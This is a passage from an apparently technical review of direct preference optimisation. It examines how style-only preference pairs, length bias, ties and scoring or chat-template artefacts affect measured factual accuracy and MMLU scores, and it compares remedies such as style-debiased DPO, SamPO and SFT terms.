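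Some of the QuALITY drop comes from broken formatting, because only 59 to 84% of responses in these runs contained an answer the scoring program could read. But formatting probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the program sampled eight responses per question and scored one of the readable ones.

The model wrote the rejected responses itself, so at the start of training the updates against them roughly average to zero, as in on-policy DPO. Harmful updates against right answers offset the useful updates against wrong ones, which may be why this training taught the model so little. The offset weakens as the model changes, and DPO can then make correct answers in the old wording less likely overall.

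### Inverting the style-only pairs

Yamamoto and Kawahara's remedy, style-debiased DPO, reverses the preference in the style-only pairs. Suppose the reward margin of pair i is the sum of a factual part and a style part, mᵢ = Fᵢ + S, where S is the same for every pair because all the chosen responses share one style and all the rejected ones another. Let p be the share of pairs in which the rejected response is wrong. Those pairs keep their usual loss, and the style-only pairs get the opposite preference with a weight w:

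$$\mathcal{L}_i=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta m_i) & \text{if the rejected response is wrong}\\[2pt]-\,w\log\sigma(-\beta m_i) & \text{if the pair is style-only}\end{cases}$$

At the start of training every margin is zero, so each pair pushes equally hard apart from the weight w. Among N pairs, Np push towards the chosen style and N(1 − p) push away from it with weight w. The style pushes cancel if

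$$Np-w\,N(1-p)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that two of five pairs have a wrong rejected response and the other three differ only in style. Ordinary DPO pushes the model five units towards the chosen style and two units towards the correct facts. With p = 2/5, the style-only pairs are subtracted with a weight of 2/3, so the style push becomes 2 × 1 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, while the two units of factual push remain. Deleting the three style-only pairs would leave two units of style push. For the Llama models, the weight is about 0.5 on QuALITY and 0.17 on AToKE.

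The cancellation is exact only on average, at the first step, and if the style difference is the same in every pair. The difference is not quite the same, because the rejected responses vary widely in length. Inversion also taught the model not to stop, because every chosen response ends soon after its answer and inversion made most of the chosen responses less likely. Early versions repeated one sentence up to the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore excluded the end-of-text token from the loss. They also added a penalty that applies if a correct rejected response becomes less likely than it was before training.

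Style-debiased DPO reached 59.2% on QuALITY and 0.982 on AToKE. The learning rate also had a large effect on QuALITY, where the model started at 56.2%:

| Learning rate | DPO, best | DPO, last | Style-debiased, best | Style-debiased, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.8 | 47.0 | 56.6 | 50.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.0 | 54.6 | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.5 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 57.2 |

Halving the learning rate removed almost all of the loss from ordinary DPO at its best checkpoint, so most of the drop to 52.8% came from training on these pairs at too high a learning rate. Style-debiased DPO still scored higher at every learning rate, but its gain over the starting model is uncertain. Across three seeds at the middle learning rate, its best checkpoints averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, and its last checkpoints averaged 56.8%. Yamamoto and Kawahara chose the best checkpoints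 by their scores on the test questions, which biases the best-checkpoint scores upward for every method in the table.

They conclude that inversion produced the gain, because accuracy fell from 59.2% to 55.8% without it. But the run without inversion used the highest learning rate, and the full method reached only 56.6% at that rate, so the fair difference is 0.8 points. At the middle learning rate, the closest comparison is ordinary DPO trained on only the pairs with a wrong rejected response. It reached 56.1%, about three points below the full method. Both comparison runs also leave out two thirds of the pairs, so neither isolates the effect of inversion.

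### Longer answers as another explanation

On QuALITY, the length of the model's answers rose from 28 words to 200 at the best checkpoint and 382 at the last. The model had moved towards the style of the longer, rejected responses. If the opposing effects on style had cancelled out throughout training, the length should have stayed about the same.

The extra length may explain much of the gain there. The test prompt asks for reasoning before the answer, but the model stopped giving any after continued pretraining. When asked why a character named Baxter couldn't use his own bathroom, it immediately chose the wrong option, both before and after ordinary DPO. After style-debiased DPO, it first recounted the plot and then chose correctly. The style-debiased model consistently answered 443 questions correctly that both other models got wrong, but it also consistently missed 303 that both others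 got right. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test the original model with a prompt that made it write at similar length.

AToKE provides better evidence for the method itself. They repeated the experiment with two other models, with these results:

| Model | Correct rejected responses | Training | AToKE | MMLU | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | Before DPO | 0.885 | 0.638 | 6 |
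| | | DPO | 0.738 | – | 40 |
| | | Style-debiased | 0.982 | 0.629 | 272 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | Before DPO | 0.844 | 0.719 | 7 |
| | | DPO | 0.485 | 0.728 | 3 |
| | | Style-debiased | 0.890 | 0.724 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 27% | Before DPO | 0.684 | 0.528 | 10 |
| | | DPO | 0.673 | 0.532 | 3 |
| | | Style-debiased | 0.916 | 0.498 | 10 |

Ordinary DPO did the most damage to the model with the most correct rejected responses and did hardly any to Gemma, whose own answers were mostly wrong. The explanation predicts this order, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Gemma also gained 0.23 from style-debiased DPO without writing longer answers, so length can't explain that gain. However, each AToKE result comes from a single seed, and Yamamoto and Kawahara don't report ordinary DPO at a lower learning rate on this test.

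### Taught facts and general knowledge

The damage from ordinary DPO was confined to facts the models had just been taught. Qwen's accuracy on AToKE fell by 0.36, but its MMLU score rose by almost a point. The average over six general benchmarks, including MMLU, also rose slightly for both Qwen and Gemma. The preference pairs covered only the newly taught material, so training on them was unlikely to change answers about law or chemistry. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rejecting correct answers can make a model worse at giving them, but weak evidence that it lowers MMLU scores.

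Style-debiased DPO did not preserve general knowledge any better than ordinary DPO. It lowered Gemma's MMLU score by three points to 0.498, which is 3.4 points below the score after ordinary DPO. The difference is too large to be sampling error, although it comes from one run. The six-benchmark average fell by 0.021 for Gemma, 0.013 for Llama on AToKE and 0.008 for Llama on QuALITY. Continued pretraining had done more harm, lowering Llama's MMLU score by 3.3 points before the QuALITY experiment and 4.5 points before the AToKE one.

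All these runs also included replay data, general preference pairs mixed in to prevent forgetting. By the published counts, replay made up about 45% of the pairs in the QuALITY runs and 10% in the Llama run on AToKE. No run left replay out, so it is unknown how much it protected the MMLU scores. A separate question is whether the taught facts were gone from the weights or the models had only stopped producing them.

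### Correcting for length

Length is the easiest style difference to correct, because anyone can count tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, proposed SamPO, which computes the margin from equally many tokens of each response. If the responses have T_w and T_l tokens, and ρ_t is the log-ratio of token t, the margin becomes

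$$m_{\text{SamPO}}=\sum_{t\in A}\rho_t(y_w)-\sum_{t\in B}\rho_t(y_l),\qquad |A|=|B|=\min(T_w,T_l)$$

where A and B are random selections of token positions. In a pair with 300 chosen tokens and 100 rejected ones, all with a log-ratio of 0.01, the ordinary margin is 2 and the SamPO margin is 0.

Lu and colleagues trained Tulu 2 13B on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The scores, with no solved examples for MMLU, were:

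| Chosen response | Training | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 55.5 | 37.2 | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Longer | DPO | 55.9 | 37.9 | 41.2 | 51.0 |
| Shorter | DPO | 54.9 | 6.0 | 34.5 | 40.6 |
| Shorter | SamPO | 55.5 | 33.9 | 41.7 | 49.7 |

Training the model to prefer shorter responses almost destroyed its ability to follow explicit instructions, as measured by IFEval, but lowered its MMLU score by only 0.7 points, which could be sampling error. Training on the same pairs with SamPO recovered most of the lost performance. The result fits Razin and colleagues' theory, which predicts that a preference for shorter responses is more disruptive than a preference for longer ones. The two sets of pairs also differ in their prompts and response content, so length may not be the only cause, but the recovery with SamPO suggests that it was the main one.

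Of the alternatives Yamamoto and Kawahara tried with their full set of QuALITY pairs, only SamPO clearly ended above the starting score, reaching 57.3%. Its answers shrank to "Answer:" and a letter, so a model can also gain on this test without reasoning at length. SamPO scored 1.2 points below the three-seed average of style-debiased DPO, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds.

Labelling responses for factual accuracy doesn't remove the length problem. Cutting false statements tends to shorten an answer, so the more accurate response in a pair is often shorter. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that models trained with DPO pick up this pattern and give much shorter answers. To prevent this, it uses only pairs whose lengths differ by at most 10%. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) swaps the labels when only the rejected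 response is true and requires a larger margin when the two differ in accuracy. But it still trains on style alone when both responses are true, because it applies the ordinary DPO loss to those pairs.

### How DPO learns style from the first step

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse style learning in a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Some features, such as accuracy, determine how good the response is. Others, such as length or politeness, only tend to accompany good responses in the training data, and Moya and colleagues call these spurious. Let Δφ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, μ the average of Δφ over all pairs, and Σ the average of ΔφΔφᵀ. If θ is the change in the feature weights since training began, then for small changes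 the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta$$

At the start θ is zero and only the first term remains, so from the first step the model learns any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected responses. Training settles where Σθ = 2μ/β. Style can still have a nonzero weight at that point, either because chosen responses have more of it on average or because it correlates with a feature that matters, in which case some of that feature's weight goes to style.

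If the chosen response is the longer one in 55% of pairs, and the length difference is scored as +1 when the chosen response is longer and −1 when it is shorter, then with all other features ignored, the weight on length multiplied by β settles at about 0.2, because σ(0.2) is about 55%. This matches how often the longer response wins, so more pairs from the same source would not change the weight. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post on this research, reports an experiment in which a small neural network's accuracy stayed near 25% on a test with the spurious correlations reversed, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

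Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and choosing at random which response to label as better. If a model favours the longer response of a tie by a margin of 2 after multiplying by β, the loss pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.12 when the longer response is labelled better, and down with a weight of 0.88 when the shorter one is. On average, the model learns to be indifferent. In the length example, making 30% of the data ties reduces the weight on length from 0.2 to 0.14, and ties with twice the difference in length reduce it to 0.07.

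Yamamoto and Kawahara's style-only pairs are ties of this kind, except that a judge finds them in existing data and their labels are all reversed instead of random. Ties with random labels have no effect at the first step, because the margin is zero, and later shrink the style weight without eliminating it. Reversed labels can cancel the average style push from the start, but they add their own bias if the estimate of p is wrong or style varies between pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test random labels, so there is no direct comparison.

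Moya and colleagues tested ties by training Llama 3.2 1B to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, almost always pointed to the same one. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Irrelevant details in the test | DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Point to the better hotel, as in training | 92.3 | 92.4 |
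| Unrelated to quality | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| Point to the worse hotel | 64.2 | 86.7 |

The ties made the model much less dependent on irrelevant details without hurting its performance on the familiar test. But the task was artificial, with known features, and did not test the model's general knowledge. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. They avoided this by changing the loss to treat a tie as a separate possible outcome.

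The main practical difficulty is finding good ties, since someone has to judge that two responses are equally good. According to the blog post, this is still easier than constructing pairs in which the better response has the less favoured style, because developers can construct those pairs only for features they can name. A varied set of ties also reduces the influence of features nobody has thought of, as long as the tied responses differ in them.

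Some ties are far more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m tanh(m/2), where m is β times the tie's margin after ordinary DPO. A tie with m = 2 therefore has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with m = 0.2. A developer can train once without ties, compute the margins of the candidate ties, and retrain with those that have the largest margins.

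With 500 ties selected this way, accuracy on the reversed hotel test was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, the chosen response was always the safer one and usually contained more emojis. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy of itself without the emojis, so the two differed only in style. When the unsafe response had more emojis instead, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Removing emojis doesn't change the facts in a response, but rewriting it for tone or length might. *Selective Tie Learning* does not settle how to build reliable ties from ordinary preference data.

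## Whether a lower score means lost knowledge

A lower MMLU score after DPO can come from lost facts, from facts that the model still stores but doesn't produce, or from correct answers that the scoring program misses. A developer has to teach the model lost facts again, but a different prompt or a better scoring program may be enough to fix the other two problems.

### Stored facts and produced facts

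*Style-Debiased DPO* expresses the difference between losing a fact and failing to produce it as a product:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}]=\Pr[\text{stored}]\times\Pr[\text{produced}\mid\text{stored}]$$

A test score can be treated as the product of two probabilities. The first is the probability that the weights contain a fact, and the second is the probability that the model gives the fact when asked, if the weights contain it. Suppose a model stores 80% of the facts on a test and produces 90% of those, so it scores 72%. After DPO it scores 60%. It may now store only two thirds of the facts and still produce 90% of them, or it may still store 80% and produce only 75% of them. It may also store and produce as much as before, while the scoring program misses one correct answer in six. Covering that case requires a third factor, the probability that the program recognises a correct answer.

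The formula also assumes that a model never answers correctly without knowing the fact, but on a multiple-choice test it can guess. If it picks at random among four options whenever it can't produce the fact, its score is 25% plus three quarters of the product. A product of 72% then gives a score of 79%, and a product of 60% gives 70%, so a twelve-point drop in the product lowers the score by nine points.

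Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that preference tuning mainly changes the second factor. They derive an upper limit on the change in the stored share, equal to a constant times the square root of half the KL divergence from the reference model. But nobody has measured the constant, so the limit can't be calculated for MMLU. The derivation also assumes that two models that give the same answers to a question store the same facts, even when those answers are wrong. This rules out the hidden knowledge that the formula was meant to describe.

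Their experiment on facts that change over time doesn't settle the matter either. They attribute the gain from style-debiased DPO to the model getting better at producing facts it had already stored, but the training responses state the tested facts, so the model may also have stored more of them. On one type of question, Qwen3 8B lost 1,001 correct answers and gained 725 after training with their method. In 72% of the losses, it gave the answer to a different case, such as another footballer's club, and in only 5% it gave the outdated fact. A model could give the answer to a different case because training had overwritten the right fact or because it retrieved the wrong one.

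The second factor can change a lot without any training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model stored but couldn't state directly. DPO that trains a model to answer briefly could therefore lower the model's score without erasing any facts.

### Unfinished and unrecognised answers

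Unfinished answers and unrecognised answers moved scores in opposite directions in a single DPO run by Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*. They adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason and answer in Cantonese. MMLU scores at each stage, and two measures of the larger model's answers, were as follows, in per cent:

| Stage | MMLU, 8B | MMLU, 30B | 30B: MMLU responses cut off | 30B: answers that are only a letter |
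|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 80.0 | 80.7 | about 4 | 99 |
| After SFT | 64.2 | 57.8 | 33.7 | 70 |
| After DPO | 69.2 | 73.7 | 7.9 | 10 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 84.3 | – | – |

After SFT, the 30-billion-parameter model often repeated its reasoning until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. On one algebra question, it reached the correct answer within 7,000 tokens, then spent another 9,000 questioning that answer. DPO largely eliminated this repetition, and the MMLU score rose by 15.9 points.

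That rise is smaller than one would expect from the number of extra answers the model finished. If no cut-off response counted as correct, the SFT model correctly answered 87% of the questions it finished, and the DPO model 80%. The extra questions may have been harder, the DPO model may have made more mistakes, or the scoring program may have missed more of its correct answers.

The scoring program had more trouble reading the answers after DPO. The prompt's instruction was to give only the letter of the chosen answer, and the program searched for that letter at the start of the response. But Cheng and colleagues had selected DPO pairs in which the chosen response had a longer final answer than the rejected one, and they had not selected for following the prompt. The model learned to write more, and the share of single-letter answers fell from 70% to 10%.

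On a set of 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the score dropped from 89.3% (75 correct answers) to 77.4% (65). Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the format, because 29 responses didn't start with a letter. That is plausible, but the scoring program must have found the right answer in at least ten of those 29, since only 55 responses started with a letter and 65 were marked correct. The program could have missed enough correct answers in the others to account for the whole drop, but only rescoring the responses would establish that it did.

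The last stage, reinforcement learning, gives better evidence about the larger model's knowledge. It gave no reward to responses without a properly formatted reasoning section, and it raised the MMLU score to 84.3%, above the score before SFT. Its training data included at most about 2,200 multiple-choice science questions, far too few to restore lost knowledge across MMLU's 57 subjects. Erased knowledge therefore can't explain most of the 23 points lost in SFT. The 8-billion-parameter model recovered only part of its loss. Its responses rarely hit the token limit, but after SFT it omitted the reasoning section from 64.5% of responses to training prompts. Even after reinforcement learning, its reasoning was about half as long as before SFT, so its remaining loss of six points could reflect shorter reasoning, lost facts or both.

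A faulty scoring program can also show a loss where there is none. An early draft of *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reported that models did much worse on MMLU when they reasoned before answering. The scoring program took the first standalone capital A, B, C or D in the response as the answer, so it would have recorded A for a response that began "A contract requires an offer". With the scoring corrected, reasoning made almost no difference in any of the six settings. Yuan's scorer, which treated "1" and "Item 1" as different answers, produced the same kind of false loss after DPO.

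### The chat template

Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters avoids errors in extracting answers from generated text, but the score still depends on the prompt. In an extreme example from *Style-Debiased DPO*, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 E2B scored 29.0% on MMLU without its chat template, barely above guessing, and a second software package gave the same result. After further pretraining on plain text about topics such as footballers' careers, the model scored 52.8% on the same test.

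The new text can't have taught the model chemistry or law. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that it restored the model's ability to continue plain text, which the test without a template requires. If the model guessed whenever it couldn't produce a fact, the share of facts it produced rose from about 5% to 37%, although the additional facts must already have been in the weights. They left the 29.0% out of their before-and-after comparison because comparing against it would have been meaningless. A developer who ran DPO on such a model and tested it without the template could report a large gain or loss that had nothing to do with knowledge.

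Adding the template doesn't always help. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions, and the template lowered every model's accuracy, usually by a lot. *Gaperon* (2025), which covers a family of French and English models, reports the higher of each model's scores with and without the template. This keeps an unsuitable format from lowering the reported score, but a before-and-after comparison of DPO could then compare a score with the template to one without it. Publishing both scores would avoid the problem.

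The format of the solved examples in a prompt can also affect the score. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B scored 36.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when the prompt gave two solved examples as plain text and used one particular wording of the instructions. When the same examples appeared as earlier turns of a chat, none of the four models tested scored below 71.9% under any of four wordings. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 5-shot MMLU test that also presents its examples as chat turns. If the model's most probable next token isn't one of the four answer letters, the program takes the most probable letter instead, so it can still score a model that has started to open its answers with a word such as "The".

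### Reward margins and logic questions

Some researchers measure the effects of preference tuning without relying on a model's written answers. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1, and tested them on 14 prompts, three of them about logic. For each prompt, Pollanen compared the model's average log-probability per token for a correct answer and an incorrect one. Pollanen calls these comparisons probes, but they measure the model's output probabilities, not its internal activations.

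For LLaMA 2 7B, the correlation between the reward margin and the logic result over the 13 runs was −0.91. For Mistral 7B, it was +0.27. A developer who chose the LLaMA run with the largest margin would therefore tend to pick one of the worst at logic. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect, and Pollanen describes LLaMA's logic results as "frozen" across the runs, so the trend was consistent but the results hardly changed. β also affects both the margin and the logic result, so the correlation doesn't establish that a larger margin causes worse logic.

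Mistral's GSM8K accuracy was highest at a β of 0.02, where its published logic result was almost neutral, at −0.02. Pollanen calls the logic results there "strongly negative" and takes the combination as evidence that a benchmark can improve while reasoning gets worse. The logic result is lower than the best one, +0.16 at a β of 0.008, but each average covers only three questions, so a single question can change it substantially. At a β of 0.01, Mistral's average of +0.04 combined one result of +2.38 with two negative ones (−0.62 and −1.62).

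Pollanen also reports that damage from DPO can persist. Over five seeds, models trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.01 averaged +0.29 on logic. Models trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12. The second group had twice as much training, which could explain the difference even if the earlier setting had no lasting effect. The study is good evidence that developers shouldn't use the reward margin to judge a model's other abilities. It doesn't measure factual knowledge, so it can't show whether a lower MMLU score comes from lost facts.

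### Studies of internal activations

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) examined how six preference-tuning methods change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B on UltraFeedback with each method. They then trained linear probes, a type of simple classifier, to tell the chosen response from the rejected one using the model's activations at the last token.

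Linear probes were worse at reading preferences from Llama and Qwen after DPO than before. To see why, Sinha and colleagues used a crosscoder, a network that learns a common set of features for two models and compares how each represents them. DPO had kept most of the original features but changed the direction of many in activation space, which may have made the preferences harder for a linear probe to read.

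This change had little visible effect on the models' answers. On MT-Bench, a test in which an LLM judge scores conversations out of ten, Llama went from 6.33 to 6.45 after DPO and Qwen from 7.35 to 7.39. ORPO, another preference-tuning method, also lowered probe accuracy, but Llama's MT-Bench score fell to 2.12. Probe accuracy is thus a poor guide to how well a tuned model answers. The probes also tested for preferences rather than facts, so a decline in their accuracy isn't a sign of forgetting. Sinha and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal, because they didn't alter any activations and measure the effect.

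*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) mapped where Llama 3.1 8B stores facts before and after post-training and found nearly identical maps, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998. Post-training is therefore unlikely to have reorganised the model's knowledge wholesale. But a model could lose 5% of its facts and keep the rest in the same places, so its MMLU score could still drop by a few points even though the maps are similar.

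### Style features and MMLU

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, did alter activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Another language model labelled the features, for instance as related to punctuation or honesty. Ferrao and colleagues left Gemma 2's weights unchanged and trained an adapter on UltraFeedback to strengthen or weaken these features at one layer. They used SimPO, a relative of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token and has no reference model.

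Switching off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time showed which features it relied on. In the 2-billion-parameter model, training had lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58. The loss rose back to 5.12 without the changes to style features, but only to 2.63 without the changes to features for concepts such as honesty and safety. The pattern was weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the concept changes. The automatic feature labels agreed only moderately with human ones in some cases, but the difference in the smaller model is too large for occasional mislabelling to explain.

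For comparison, they trained the smaller Gemma 2 with ordinary SimPO, which updates all the weights, and tested a version of the larger one that SimPO's developers had already trained and published. They also trained new adapters that couldn't use style features:

| Model | Training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 30.1 | 53.5 |
| 2B | SimPO on all weights | 50.3 | 4.4 |
| 2B | Adapter | 42.0 | 7.1 |
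| 2B | Adapter without style features | 42.3 | 2.0 |
| 9B | None | 33.9 | 75.7 |
| 9B | SimPO on all weights | 58.2 | 77.8 |
| 9B | Adapter | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| 9B | Adapter without style features | 40.5 | 18.6 |

Preference tuning is very unlikely to have taught both models as much as their score gains suggest, because the starting scores are implausibly low. A model that solves three quarters of the GSM8K problems should score much higher than 33.9% on MMLU. The test format probably suppressed the original scores, as it did for Gemma 4, and training made the models better at answering in that format. The adapter results support this explanation because MMLU scores rose by 10 to 12 points even though the original weights never changed and the adapter was trained only on general preference pairs. Most of the knowledge behind the gain must therefore already have been in the model.

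Removing style features raised one MMLU score by 0.4 points and lowered the other by 3.2. Ferrao and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that preference tuning works largely through style, but not that changes in style lower MMLU scores. Their results are also a reason not to use MMLU as a general check. The 9-billion-parameter model with the full adapter gained ten points on MMLU, while its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2% because its writing had become incoherent.

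### Tests that separate the explanations

A developer who sees a lower score after DPO can run several checks that take little compute. They should run each one on both the model after DPO and its reference model. The table gives the result to expect under each explanation.

| Check | Facts lost from the weights | Facts stored but not produced | Correct answers missed by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
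| Read some of the answers marked wrong | They are wrong | They are wrong | Many are right |
| Score by letter probabilities and by generated text | Both scores fall | Either or both may fall | Only the generated-text score falls |
| Change the wording or template, or allow reasoning | The loss remains | The loss shrinks with some prompts | The loss depends on the form of the answer |
| Retrain briefly on unrelated questions in the test format | The loss remains | Most of the loss disappears | Most of the loss disappears |

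*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) is a good model for the second check. It scored multiple-choice tests from probabilities when the model answered directly and from generated text when the model reasoned first. It also reports the number of generated answers the scoring program couldn't read, which was zero both before and after training. Every study that scores generated text could publish this number, though it doesn't count answers where the program reads the wrong letter. Scoring from probabilities narrows the possible explanations for some results, such as the loss of about three points that Kim and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B. The model may have lost the facts, or it may only have become worse at picking the right letter with that prompt.

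Changing the prompt can lower any model's score, so the tuned model's results need to be compared with the reference model's. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) reports that shuffling the answer options reduced the accuracy of every model tested, though by different amounts. A developer should therefore check whether the gap between the two models changes, rather than whether the tuned model's score drops.

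Brief retraining is the most informative of these checks. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one task and then another, and its accuracy on the first collapsed within 150 training steps. The researchers retrained it on half of the first task's data and tested it on facts that weren't in that half. Accuracy returned to almost 100%, or to 96% when they finished training on the second task before retraining. The retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), one to three passes over 50 to 100 examples are often enough to reverse this kind of loss.

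For MMLU, the retraining questions should teach the format without teaching any exam material. Four-option questions about short invented stories would work, because the answer is in the story. Suppose the reference model scores 60% and the DPO model 55%, and the same retraining brings them to 61% and 60.5%. Only half a point of the original five-point gap is left, which is strong evidence that the DPO model still had nearly all the knowledge. If retraining brings them to 61% and 56%, the DPO model may have lost the facts, but the evidence for that is much weaker, because the retraining may have failed to repair whatever DPO changed.

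## Trials of remedies

If a proposed cause lowers MMLU scores, removing it should restore them. A trial can test this only if ordinary DPO lowered the score in the first place. The remedy must also keep most of the preference gain, because training less usually does less damage. Suppose ordinary DPO loses four points on MMLU and gains ten in preference accuracy, while DPO with the remedy loses two and gains five. Stopping the ordinary run halfway might have had the same effect. Few published trials meet both conditions.

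### A larger β, a lower learning rate and early stopping

Raising β, lowering the learning rate and stopping early all keep the model closer to the reference model. A lower learning rate shrinks every step from the start. Raising β fivefold multiplies the first gradients by about five, but this hardly changes the first steps because Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each gradient by its recent typical size. A larger β mainly makes each preference pair stop affecting training sooner, so it is unlikely to prevent very early damage, such as the drop on Yuan's labelling task in the first 20 steps.

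Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried several values of β on Qwen1.5-7B in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. A larger β raised the average score on 12 benchmarks but lowered the scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. A very small β hurt both the benchmark average and the scores on those two tests. At 0.001, the MT-Bench score was 6.25, down from 6.97 before DPO. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off between 0.01 and 0.5 and settled on 0.1. In both studies, β mostly moved the model along this trade-off, as one would expect if it only controls how much the model changes.

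Kim and colleagues also provide the best measurement of the effects of training on less data. They measured preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. For Llama 3.1 8B, DPO on all the harmlessness pairs raised preference accuracy by 8.67 points and lowered the average of five general benchmarks by 5.42. DPO on a random 5% of the pairs raised preference accuracy by 7.00 points and lowered the benchmark average by 1.08. Using the smaller sample sacrificed about a fifth of the preference gain but avoided most of the benchmark loss, including two thirds of the loss on MMLU, without any new method.

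Most of the full run's training thus did damage and taught the model little about the preference. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, likewise found on 13 benchmarks that preference-tuning methods often do nearly as well with a small part of the data. Training on a random subset is therefore the fairest baseline for any remedy, but few papers include one.

Less evidence exists on the learning rate. Halving it removed most of the loss in Yamamoto and Kawahara's QuALITY experiment, at least at the best checkpoint. That training was meant to raise accuracy on the same questions, so the result doesn't show how much of a style preference a model would still learn at the lower rate.

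Early stopping helps only if damage builds up as training continues. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found this to be largely true in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, where they repeatedly trained OpenLLaMA-3B on the best of its own responses. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense scores first rose and then fell. Stopping early reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. In Yuan's experiment, by contrast, accuracy on the labelling task was lowest partway through and then recovered slightly, so stopping at that point would have left the model less accurate than finishing the run.

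### Protecting the chosen response

Other remedies target likelihood displacement. The simplest adds an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

Here |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen response and λ sets the strength of the term. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang et al., 2024) used this kind of loss to train on reasoning problems. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu et al., 2024) derived an SFT term from theory to guard against overrating responses that the preference data hardly cover.

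The SFT term gains influence relative to the DPO term during training. With β at 0.1, DPO's weight on the chosen response falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.001 at a margin of 46. The SFT term's weight stays at 0.005 if λ is 1 and the response has 200 tokens. That is a tenth of DPO's weight at first and five times its weight later, so by the end of a long run the model is mostly being trained to imitate the chosen responses.

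DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m-\lambda\max(0,\,-\rho(y_w))\,]\big)\Big]$$

Suppose λ is 5. A pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 keeps its margin of 5. A pair with log-ratios of −1 and −6 also has a margin of 5, but a penalty of 5 cancels it, so the loss is the same as if the model had learned nothing from the pair.

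If displacement of the chosen response were the main cause of lower scores, both remedies should prevent the losses. Two experiments suggest that keeping the chosen response likely is not enough. Yuan and the byte-level Qwen developers both used a term that does this, but their models still became much less accurate on another task. Neither ran the same training without the term, so it may have reduced the damage.

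Adding the SFT term could itself lower the MMLU score further unless the chosen responses are close to what the model would write. In experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues, SFT on chosen responses from other sources lowered MMLU more than DPO did.

### Limiting the push on the rejected response

IPO addresses a different weakness of DPO, the lack of an upper bound on the margin. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a target:

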